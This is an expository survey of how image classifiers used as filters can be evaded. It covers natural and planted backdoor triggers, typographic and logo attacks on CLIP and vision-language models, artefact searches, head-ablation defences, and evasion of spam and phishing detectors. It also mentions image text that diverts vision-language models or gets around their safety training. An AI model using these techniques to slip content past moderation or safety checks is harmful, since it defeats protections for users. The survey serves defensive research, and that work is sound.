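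Reese and colleagues found weaker triggers in a collection of traffic-sign classifiers, some with planted backdoors and some without. They optimised patches covering 5 to 15 percent of a sign. Apart from patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80 percent of the images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain noise and unfamiliar signs of the same size nearly always had success rates below 10 percent, though black patches sometimes did better.

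The two results may both be right, since many of the traffic-sign models had some training against adversarial perturbations and their task was different. A natural trigger has no guaranteed strength, because nobody designed the training data to make it work. An attacker has to find out whether a particular one is strong enough, while someone planting a backdoor can add training examples until the planted trigger is strong enough.

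### Whether anyone can tell the two apart

Many defences against planted backdoors look for training images that seem out of place. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this cannot work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Detecting an outlier requires knowing what is normal, and nobody has a precise description of how photographs are distributed. An attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in ordinary pictures.

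The researchers demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats. They didn't change the labels, which were still correct. A network trained on these images was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat if the picture included a hat.

A photographer who likes putting hats on cats could contribute the same pictures without any bad intent. The training set and the resulting network would be the same as in an attack. Examining the images or labels could not reveal whether there had been one, because the difference is in how the pictures got there.

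Existing defences get around this by making an extra assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often break it. Some assume that planted examples produce unusual intermediate values, but an attacker can design examples that do not. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a hat may be too large. Still others assume that learning the planted examples does not help the network with clean ones, but correctly labelled examples, like the cats in hats, can help.

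Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as any rule that returns 1 if an image has some property and 0 if it does not. Let S be the full training set and Φ(S) the examples in it that have the feature. To measure strength, they imagine training many networks on random subsets S′ of S. The quantity

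g_φ(k) = average of f(z; S′) over examples z in Φ(S), using subsets S′ that contain exactly k examples with the feature but not z

says how well the networks do on such examples after seeing k others. Here f is the classification margin, roughly how far the score for the example's label is ahead of the competition. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

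For instance, if the average margin rises from −2 to 3 as the number of examples goes from 0 to 250, the average strength over that range is 5/250, or 0.02 per example. The strength of a successful planted trigger must be large at some point in the range, because networks trained without the trigger fail on the relabelled images, while networks trained on enough of those images succeed.

Researchers added a small red square to 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10 and relabelled all of those images to one class. They then trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily as the number of other such images in the training half increased, while the margin on clean images hardly changed.

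They then used an approximation of feature strength to find and remove suspicious training examples. In the first of eight tests, the trigger had reduced accuracy on marked images to 19.9 percent. Removing these examples and retraining raised it to 85.1 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent. The assumption is therefore useful against the planted triggers they tried, although training 100,000 networks takes a lot of computation.

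Feature strength depends on the labels in the training set, so a core feature can also be strong, and strength alone does not identify a shortcut. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. They expect sky and grass to be weak features, but a weak feature in this sense may still affect decisions.

A trigger's measured strength can also fall close to zero once a network has seen enough examples. In one test with the trigger in 5 percent of images, adding more marked images made almost no difference to networks trained on half of the data. The trigger still worked very well, with accuracy on marked images at only 12.9 percent, but the researchers had to use smaller subsets to detect it. A natural cue that appears in thousands of training pictures might escape notice for the same reason.

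A related result concerns the finished model rather than the data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that a malicious trainer can backdoor a large class of networks while keeping them statistically close to honestly trained ones. Even someone who can read every weight has little chance of telling the two apart.

Neither result prevents an auditor from finding a trigger such as a bird feeder. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is about whether somebody planted a feature, and an operator can measure the feature's effect without knowing that. An operator worried about evasion usually cares more about the effect than about where the feature came from.

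*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses "natural backdoor" in a different sense. It searches existing image collections for ordinary objects that often appear next to the things being classified. These pictures could be used to train a backdoor triggered by a physical object, sparing researchers from taking the photographs themselves. But someone still has to relabel the pictures and train a model on them. The published version, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, makes clear that relabelling turns the pictures into training samples for an attack. The link between the object and the wrong class is therefore added to natural photographs. A bird feeder can act as a trigger without relabelling, because networks already learned the association from the original labels.

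### The tennis ball problem

Khaddaj and colleagues also describe triggers that work without changes to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a classifier more likely to predict "deer".

The tennis ball is a poor example of a shortcut because the edited picture does contain a tennis ball, and the ball is a core feature of the class "tennis ball". ImageNet gives each picture one label, but a photograph of a dog with a ball has two reasonable labels, so a network that labels it "tennis ball" is not wrong.

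It could still get an image past a gate, for a different reason. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1:

p_dog = e^(score for dog) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Suppose the score for "dog" is 5 and the exponentials of the other classes' scores add up to 1. The probability of "dog" is then 148/149, or 99 percent. Now add a ball that gives "tennis ball" a score of 7. The score for "dog" stays at 5, but its probability falls to 148/(148 + 1,097 + 1), about 12 percent, so a filter that blocks pictures with a "dog" probability above 50 percent would let this one through.

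If the filter had a separate yes-or-no output for dogs, the same score would still give a probability of 99 percent. The weakness comes from making the classes compete. A shortcut attack would have to lower the evidence for the dog or exploit a false association with another class. An auditor can distinguish class competition from a shortcut attack by looking at the scores before the softmax, or by checking whether the new answer correctly describes something in the edited picture.

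By that test, the baseball on the whale is a better example. The network had a category for baseballs but labeled the picture "great white shark", which is wrong for everything in it. The bees on the feeder also pass, since there was no hummingbird. A feeder alone is less clear. ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes do not include bird feeders, so the network had no correct label available and might have chosen the nearest one. A horse with antlers is still a horse, so the network made a real error by giving too much weight to one part of the animal, but antlers are a relevant feature because they help identify deer.

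### Why triggers work on more than one network

Training on the same hummingbird pictures rewards two networks for noticing feeders, even if their architectures differ, so the same trigger should work on both. In related experiments on adversarial examples, Jetley and Lord (2018) found that networks were most vulnerable to changes along the same directions in image space that they used to classify images correctly.

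Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that perturbations designed to produce one particular wrong class tend to transfer less well between architectures than those designed to cause any error.

Tao and colleagues found direct evidence that the training data affect a network's triggers. They trained three networks on random selections of 80 percent of CIFAR-10 and looked for a trigger on each. All three triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels, and each one worked on the other two networks for 81 to 96 percent of images. The selections overlapped heavily, so this was an easy test.

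Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, but one trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4 percent of the time there and 72.4 percent of the time on the ResNet-50. It showed recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's trigger looked like random pixels. This would be expected if meaningful features come from the data and random-looking ones partly reflect a network's design. An attack can therefore transfer because it contains core features of another class, as the tennis ball does, rather than because it uses a shortcut.

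Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that can be used to test the feeder and similar features on many more networks. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and every photograph shows the feature without the class. For each class, they calculated the AUC for ranking real examples above these photographs. A network that ignored the feature should score 1.

| Network | Training images | Average score |
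|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained against perturbations | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.931 |

The researchers found the features using the first network, but all the others were affected too, including ViT-B and VOLO-D5. Unlike the first network, these two are not convolutional, and they were not used to choose the photographs. The scores probably exaggerate the problem for typical pictures, because every photograph had to mislead at least two of four networks to enter the dataset.

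Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved the score of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910 and that of ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917. This larger dataset has labels for some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is less likely to treat a feeder as a sign of a hummingbird.

The choice of model also matters. VOLO-D5, trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.079 higher than ConvNeXt-L trained on the same images, almost as much as ConvNeXt-L gained from the larger collection. Some classes improved little despite the better averages. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k still relied heavily on the American flag to recognise flagpoles and on storefronts to recognise bookshops.

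These results mean that an attacker who cannot examine a gate's classifier can usefully search a public network for candidate triggers, particularly one trained on similar images. A trigger found this way may still fail, because the gate's classifier may have been trained on different images, given the feature less weight, or had a separate category for it. Operators can also use this transfer to choose what to test, since a feature that misleads several public networks is worth trying on their own classifier.

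## Text, logos and graphics in vision-language models

An attacker usually has to search for a trigger that works on an ImageNet network, but with a vision-language model such as CLIP, the name of the desired category is often a trigger. Placing a piece of paper with that word on it beside an object can change the classification. Logos and other graphics sometimes have the same effect. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation among the uses of CLIP, so this weakness matters for gatekeeping.

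### Classifying by comparison with words

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. To classify an image, an operator writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a clock". The model picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's, measured by the cosine similarity:

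cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image's embedding, v is the phrase's embedding, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The operator can change the categories by rewriting the phrases, without retraining the model.

Small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability, because OpenAI's CLIP models multiply the similarities by 100 before applying the softmax function. With two categories, a lead of 0.02 gives odds of e² to 1, or a probability of about 88 percent. In an example from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a model shown a photograph of a clock beside the handwritten word "taxi" assigned a probability of 87.6 percent to "taxi" and 12.4 percent to "clock".

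### How captions teach a model to read

CLIP's training rewards high similarity between an image and its own caption and low similarity between that image and other captions. If the caption repeats words visible in the image, the model can match the two by reading those words alone. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call such captions "parrot captions" in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*.

In a study of nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, text-recognition software detected text in about 55 percent of the images. In about 61 percent of those, at least one visible word also appeared in the caption. Across all the images studied, 15 percent of caption words were visible in the picture, or 30 percent counting near matches to allow for recognition errors.

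Erasing the text from images that contained it lowered their average similarity to their captions, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP, from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas in the shape of other images' text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words. LAION's creators had used the same CLIP model to discard images that did not match their captions well. That filter favoured images with parrot captions, which repeat the text in the image, and models later trained on those images learned to recognise text.

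Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on 3 million pairs each. A ResNet-50 version reached 19.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet when every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, close to the 20.4 percent it reached with a random sample. Accuracy was 1.2 percent when every caption word also appeared in the image. The repetition therefore did far more harm than the text itself, although the captions that repeated the text were also shorter.

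However, the ability to read text in images is useful for some tasks. The researchers trained two versions of BLIP, another vision-language model, one with images containing text and one without. The version trained with those images correctly answered 19.1 percent of questions about writing in pictures, compared with 13.7 percent for the other. It did slightly worse on questions about ordinary photographs (68.9 against 71.2 percent).

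### The apple and the iPod

According to the contribution notes by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text. In the best-known demonstration, from 2021, CLIP classified a picture of an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also mentions a dog that was classified as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls these *typographic attacks* and notes that they require only pen and paper.

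The apple labeled "iPod" differs from the tennis ball that changes a classifier's answer to "tennis ball", because the picture of the apple contains no iPod. The word "iPod" often appears in web pictures of iPods, but it does not make an object an iPod, so it is a shortcut feature for an object classifier.

### The carton watermark

Networks trained without captions can also respond to writing. In ImageNet, many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there, but none of the test pictures of cartons do. Li, Evtimov and colleagues report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that a standard ResNet-50 recognised 48 percent of those test pictures, compared with 76 percent across all classes.

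The researchers then put a transparent watermark with different Chinese characters on every ImageNet test picture. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points. The average overall loss across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Three CLIP models lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. That gain is only six to eight pictures, since ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. But Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, which would explain why CLIP learned the association too.

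The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, much less than its accuracy fell, so many of the new errors probably involved other classes. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for such classes by adding seven random characters to 998 pictures and checking how well each class's score separated marked pictures from unmarked ones. Across 20 networks, Chinese characters also raised the scores of classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is reasonable evidence.

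The characters consistently lowered the scores of some other classes. That effect could matter more for evading a gate, because an evader wants to lower the forbidden class's score. But the test measured only how reliably a score moved, and a reliable shift may be too small to change a decision.

### Searching for artefacts

A defender can anticipate typographic attacks that use a category's exact name. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) studied additions to images that are harder to predict: text that does not match the category name, graphics that contain text, and graphics without text. For the category "Japan", they found the string "J^P^N", a logo with the words "Japan Cloud", and red-and-white designs that resemble the national flag.

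The artefacts came from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. The researchers used CLIP to find the images closest to phrases such as "a photo of a graphic" and kept the top 1 percent, about 87,000 artefacts. They then used text-recognition software to sort these by whether they contained text, and removed text that exactly matched a category name.

To find artefacts that favour a target category c*, they pasted each one at a random position into pictures from the other categories. The impact score of artefact a is the share of the altered images that the model assigns to the target:

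P_c*(a) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i^a) = c*]

Here x_i^a is the i-th of n pictures after adding the artefact, f gives the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is c* and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer changes to "Japan" for 7 of 10 pictures, the score is 0.7. The researchers kept the highest-scoring artefacts and then looked for the position where each worked best. The search requires only the model's answers.

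Ten pictures per category were enough to estimate the effect. In a search this large, some candidates will score well by luck, so the researchers measured the final success rates on new pictures.

They also checked that the artefacts did not work merely by covering the object. For each picture, they blanked out the area where the artefact would go. They discarded the pictures that the model then got wrong and calculated the attack success rate from the rest. This rules out hidden content as the main cause, but it does not show how often a randomly chosen logo would succeed.

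### How well the artefacts worked

Qraitem and colleagues tested the artefacts on five classification tasks: a person's gender, a person's age group, whether a person was smiling or frowning, the make of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. Each artefact was a tenth of the image's size. The best had a success rate of about 90 percent. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without text. Combining a text artefact with a graphic raised the success rate to nearly 100 percent in some cases.

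OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the models. SigLIP, a similar model, was moderately less vulnerable. It is trained to judge whether each image and caption match, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the matching caption from several. LLaVA, which connects an image encoder from CLIP to a language model, did about as well as SigLIP. The researchers suggest that LLaVA benefited from further training on a smaller, curated set of images with fewer logos.

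Artefacts found on one model kept up to 90 percent of their effectiveness on another, as expected of features learned from similar web data. Effectiveness dropped most when the second model was SigLIP, but many attacks still worked.

The attacks worked better on the tasks about people than on aircraft and countries. The researchers suspect this is because text appears with people especially often on the web. The number of categories may also matter. When the only choices are smiling and frowning, any error gives the attacker the intended result, but with more categories the model can give a wrong answer that the attacker did not want. A gate that only allows or blocks is closer to the two-category case.

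Smaller and more transparent artefacts worked less well, with the sharpest decline for graphics without text. Because smaller and more transparent artefacts are also less conspicuous to a human reviewer, an attacker must trade effectiveness against the risk of being noticed.

### Describing the artefact in the prompt

One defence is to mention the artefact in every category phrase. If a picture of a dog has the word "cat" on it, the operator can compare the picture with "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it", "a photo of a cat with 'cat' written on it", and so on for the other categories. All the phrases then match the written word, so the model's choice should depend more on the animal.

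This works for text because software can copy the words into the phrase. For graphics, Qraitem and colleagues used a detector to find logos and symbols and a captioning model to describe them, for example as a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol. They asked LLaVA itself to describe the artefacts before answering.

The defence lowered attack success rates by at most 15 percent relative to ordinary prompts, so an attack that worked on 90 percent of pictures would still work on at least 76 percent. Text remained the most effective kind of artefact, and the defence helped least against graphics without text. The defence also depends on the detector finding the artefact, and a detector that did so reliably might be more useful for sending the picture to a human reviewer.

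### Handwritten notes and newer models

Newer models combine an image encoder with a large language model and answer questions about a picture. Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether misleading words also cause these models to make mistakes. Nine people took 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock with "taxi". In a control version, the researchers painted over the writing but left the note.

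They asked each model to choose between the object and the written word. A model that guessed would be right half of the time.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
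| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 models that classify by similarity, as CLIP does, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average, and digitally added words lowered it by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

GPT-4o did far better than CLIP, but it still made errors on about 3 percent of these simple pictures. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old, and later models may do better. The test favours the attack in one respect, because the written word was always one of the two possible answers. An attacker who knows a gate's categories could do the same, but one who has to guess them might choose a word that matches none.

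Besides suggesting a category, text inside an image can act as an instruction to a vision-language model. *QuISE* (2026) cites earlier work in which such text diverted a model from its task or got around its safety training.

### Larger models and better-curated data

Larger models and more training data generally reduce the effect of the carton watermark, but network design matters too. When trained only on ImageNet, a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, had nearly the same ordinary accuracy as the ResNet-50, but the watermark lowered the transformer's accuracy by 8.7 points and the ResNet-50's by 26.7. RegNet lost 14.1 points when trained on ImageNet alone and 6.5 when pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Every model Li and colleagues tested lost at least 3 points.

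Making CLIP larger does not reliably protect it against misleading words. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and vulnerability. Qraitem and colleagues found that the largest of three image encoders was more vulnerable to text, probably because it read better. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading words. The share of photographs classified as the written word rose from 30.8 percent for the smallest model to 45.8 percent for the second largest, then fell to 32.5 percent for the largest.

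A larger language model seems to help. The three LLaVA models in the table use the same image encoder, yet the version with 34 billion parameters did much better than the two smaller ones. Other factors also matter, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, was right on 71 percent of the pictures with words, compared with 84.9 percent for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

The effect of curating training data depends on how the images are chosen. Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same design trained on different collections. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection was right on 88.7 percent of the pictures with handwritten words, compared with 71.2 percent for a model trained after filtering by similarity scores from OpenAI's CLIP. This fits the finding that such scores favour parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image. Qraitem and colleagues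 found that models trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, were only slightly less vulnerable to artefacts than models trained on LAION-400M.

Removing pictures with text from the training data addresses the cause more directly. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION images in which their software had found no text. The model gave a picture of a word and the word itself an average similarity of 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet was lower, at 52.6 percent against 63.3, but OpenAI's model had almost four times as many training images. With training sets of 12 million images each, leaving out pictures with text raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36 to 40.9 percent. The main drawbacks may therefore be a smaller training set and a weaker ability to read.

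### Switching off the parts that read

Another approach weakens a trained model's ability to read. Many versions of CLIP are transformers, which divide an image into square patches and use units called *attention heads* to pass information between them. An extra element, the class token, collects information from the patches and produces the final embedding.

Hufe and colleagues checked how well simple classifiers could recover the written word from the class token after each layer. Their accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99 percent at the end. To find the heads responsible, the researchers calculated how much of each head's attention went to patches with text:

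T = sum over images of (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

They then went through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. They switched a head off if doing so improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. No model lost more than about 10 percent of its heads. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with words added, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points.

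The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. Misleading words had lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percent, and switching off heads raised it by up to 19.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues found the heads with a different calculation that took less than a minute and needed no labelled images. They tested five CLIP models on pictures to which an image editor had added misleading words in realistic styles. Average accuracy rose from 57.7 to 77 percent, and the share of pictures classified as the written word fell from 34 to 10 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than a point.

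An earlier method, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a trained token to each category phrase. It averaged 70.1 percent in the same comparison.

The gains were much smaller for models that answer questions. When Liu and colleagues switched off attention heads in the image encoder, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on a test with misleading words rose from 70.1 to 71.7 percent, and that of InternVL3.5-14B did not change. Hufe and colleagues had warned that these models also use information from individual image patches, which their own defence does not change. But Liu and colleagues switched the heads off for all patches and still gained little, so other parts of the encoder may also carry information about the words.

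An attacker who knows about the defence could look for an attack that still works. Hufe and colleagues did not test this, arguing that typographic attacks cannot be optimised with gradients. But the artefact search does not use gradients, so an attacker could run it on the defended model. The search might also find graphics without text, which neither team tested and which may affect the embedding through other heads.

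*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found that the heads it switches off respond more to the appearance of writing than to its meaning. Scrambled characters affected them much as real words did, so changing the wording or the font should not defeat the defence. The evaluation did not cover handwriting, heavily distorted letters or very faint text.

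Switching off these heads also makes a model worse at reading text that matters. *QuISE* proposes editing only the image text that is irrelevant to the question. A gatekeeping classifier is given the same question for every image, so its operator can decide in advance whether text matters. For example, a firearms filter could ignore most writing, but a filter for written threats has to read it.

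## What is known from deployed systems

Laboratory studies show that a classifier is vulnerable to shortcut attacks, but not that anyone carries them out. To classify a real evasion as a shortcut attack, an investigator must show that the forbidden content was still there after the change, that the changed feature was correlated with the label in the training data but didn't make the label correct, and that the change altered the classifier's decision. Anyone can check the first condition by looking at the image, but checking the other two requires the training data and the ability to run the classifier on the image with and without the change, which outsiders rarely have.

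### Image spam

Image spam is an early case of people using pictures to get past an automated filter. Email filters in the early 2000s looked for telltale words, so spammers put their advertising text inside images, which the filters could not read. According to *Trends in Combating Image Spam E-mails* (2012), filter makers then added optical character recognition to extract the text, and later used classifiers that judged the image itself. Image spam's share of all spam is uncertain. That review puts it at about 30 percent, while *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) puts it at up to 85 percent.

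Spammers adapted to the new filters by distorting images so that OCR misread the text. Some filters recognised copies of known spam images by their signatures, so spammers made arbitrary changes to each copy of a template. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection* (2022) also describes images assembled from pieces like a jigsaw and images with randomised pixels.

Most of these tactics hid the evidence that a message was spam rather than exploiting a classifier's shortcuts. An advertisement's words identify it as spam, but a text-only filter cannot process words in an image. Distorting the letters makes them hard for OCR to extract while leaving them legible to people. The altered templates come closer to a shortcut attack, because changing a few pixels does not affect whether a message is an advertisement, but the signatures they evade each record one known image rather than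 a learned correlation.

In email, the closest parallel to exploiting shortcut features is adding words typical of legitimate messages, but Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek measured this tactic with simulated spammers. Gilmer and colleagues say that spammers in practice commonly misspell words that filters associate with spam, which again disguises relevant evidence.

Spammers did not need to compute anything against a model to evade image classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021) reported no known cases of image spammers using adversarial perturbations, although it predicted that some would start soon.

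### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords or other personal data. Some detectors take a screenshot of a page and check whether it resembles a well-known brand. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), argues that real attackers rely on simple tactics and uses one such detector to support this.

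The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, but a search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Few researchers had studied systems in use. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63 percent used image data but only 20 percent included experiments on real systems.

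A security company then gave the researchers access to the logs of its phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages related to the 40 most frequently imitated domains, and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The other pages they inspected were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

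Most of the 100 candidate pages had something wrong with the logo or the company's name. The name was in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 13 had no logo. Some pages combined several changes. Many of the changes interfere with OCR, which image spammers had also disrupted years earlier.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the changes were unlikely to result from gradient computations, but they could not be certain. An image alone does not show how somebody made it, and the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they said that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

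The case study is better evidence that attackers use simple tactics than that they exploit shortcut features, because blurring or restyling a logo changes the evidence that the detector is supposed to use. The eight pages with altered background patterns are the most plausible shortcut attacks, but a pattern behind a logo may just make the logo harder to recognise. Some of the changes may also have been accidental, since a careless copy can have a blurry logo too.

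The sample may also leave out the most successful evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that classifies a page as phishing if its resemblance to a brand scores above an upper threshold and as harmless if it scores below a lower one. Only pages in between go to analysts. A phishing page changed enough to score below the lower threshold never enters the queue that researchers study.

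### Whether the altered pages still work

An edit that gets a phishing page past the detector helps the attacker only if visitors still believe the page. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had scored between the two thresholds and found that most were poorly made. They selected 18 pages of varying quality, added two legitimate ones, and showed screenshots to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand.

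The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4. The first five averaged about 4.5, while a page with no resemblance to the original scored about 3. Some pages can therefore confuse a detector and still convince most people. The study probably overstates how convincing the pages would be in practice, because participants judged only how they looked. Participants also saw the most convincing pages first, so the lower ratings at the end may partly reflect growing suspicion.

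Attackers also have to consider their own time, which laboratory studies rarely measure. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants edited the code of ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people worked until the last of the competition's 42 days. A single person finished third with 608 queries in 12 days. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of effort, and an attacker may prefer a crude change that takes a few minutes to an optimised one that takes weeks.

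### Seven detectors on real phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of visual phishing detectors on real pages, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They started with 15.7 million web addresses that the Anti-Phishing Working Group had collected from security companies, banks and internet providers between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software opened 6.1 million of them. They grouped similar screenshots, discarded groups of 20 or fewer, and labelled the rest by inspecting three examples from each group. This left 2.16 million pages in 4,190 groups, imitating 270 brands.

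About 20 percent of the groups contained 80 percent of the screenshots, so the researchers took at most 1,000 pages from each group. The final 451,514 pages cover many designs without a few dominating, but detection rates on this set do not estimate the share of all phishing traffic that a detector would catch.

The researchers gave the detectors the same information about brands and retrained those that needed it. They ran six detectors on the full set. The table shows the results with an updated list of logos and screenshots. "Known brands" are the 110 brands on that list, which account for 312,355 of the pages. The researchers measured false alarms on a separate set of 2,500 archived screenshots of legitimate sites.

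| Detector | Main comparison | Detected, known brands | Detected, all brands | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logo | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logo | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logo against screenshot | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshot | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshot | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

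PhishZoo's high detection rate means little because the detector also flagged nearly every legitimate page. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, relies on costly web searches, so the researchers ran it on one page from each group. It detected 22 percent of these and raised no false alarms.

All seven detectors did worse than in their original publications. Ji and colleagues reported an average fall of 20.7 percent from curated to real data. Several ordinary causes contribute to this fall, so the figure does not measure the effect of evasion. A detector cannot match a page to a brand that is not on its list, and the three detectors that compare logos lost between 13 and 19 points when the test included such brands. Outdated lists also reduced detection. Adding newer logos raised Phishpedia's detection rate on known brands from 74.5 to 88 percent on the same phishing pages.

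Other misses came from the detectors' safeguards against false alarms. PhishIntention checks whether a page asks for login details, and more than half of the 4,190 sample pages did not. DynaPhish has a list of forbidden words, which ruled out 44 percent of the same pages.

### What the missed pages looked like

Ji and colleagues manually reviewed 6,000 missed pages, 1,000 for each detector except DynaPhish. They could not identify the causes for the two detectors that compare whole screenshots, because too many parts of a page could be responsible. For the other four, they sorted the pages into those whose logo closely resembled the real one and those that had a visible difference.

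About 40 percent of these 4,000 pages had a closely matching logo, and the other 60 percent had a visible difference. The most common difference was an outdated logo, on 11 percent of the pages. Some attackers may have chosen an old logo to evade detection, but others may have reused an old copy of the site. The logo was missing on 5 percent.

Differences outside the logo are better candidates for shortcut attacks. The researchers recorded a background image or added text on about 10 percent of the pages, and neither changes which company the page imitates. But the review shows only that these differences were present on pages the detector missed, because nobody tested whether it would catch the pages with the text removed or the background restored. Extra text can also stop a detector from finding the logo, which doesn't require the detector to have learned that such text is a sign of a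 harmless page.

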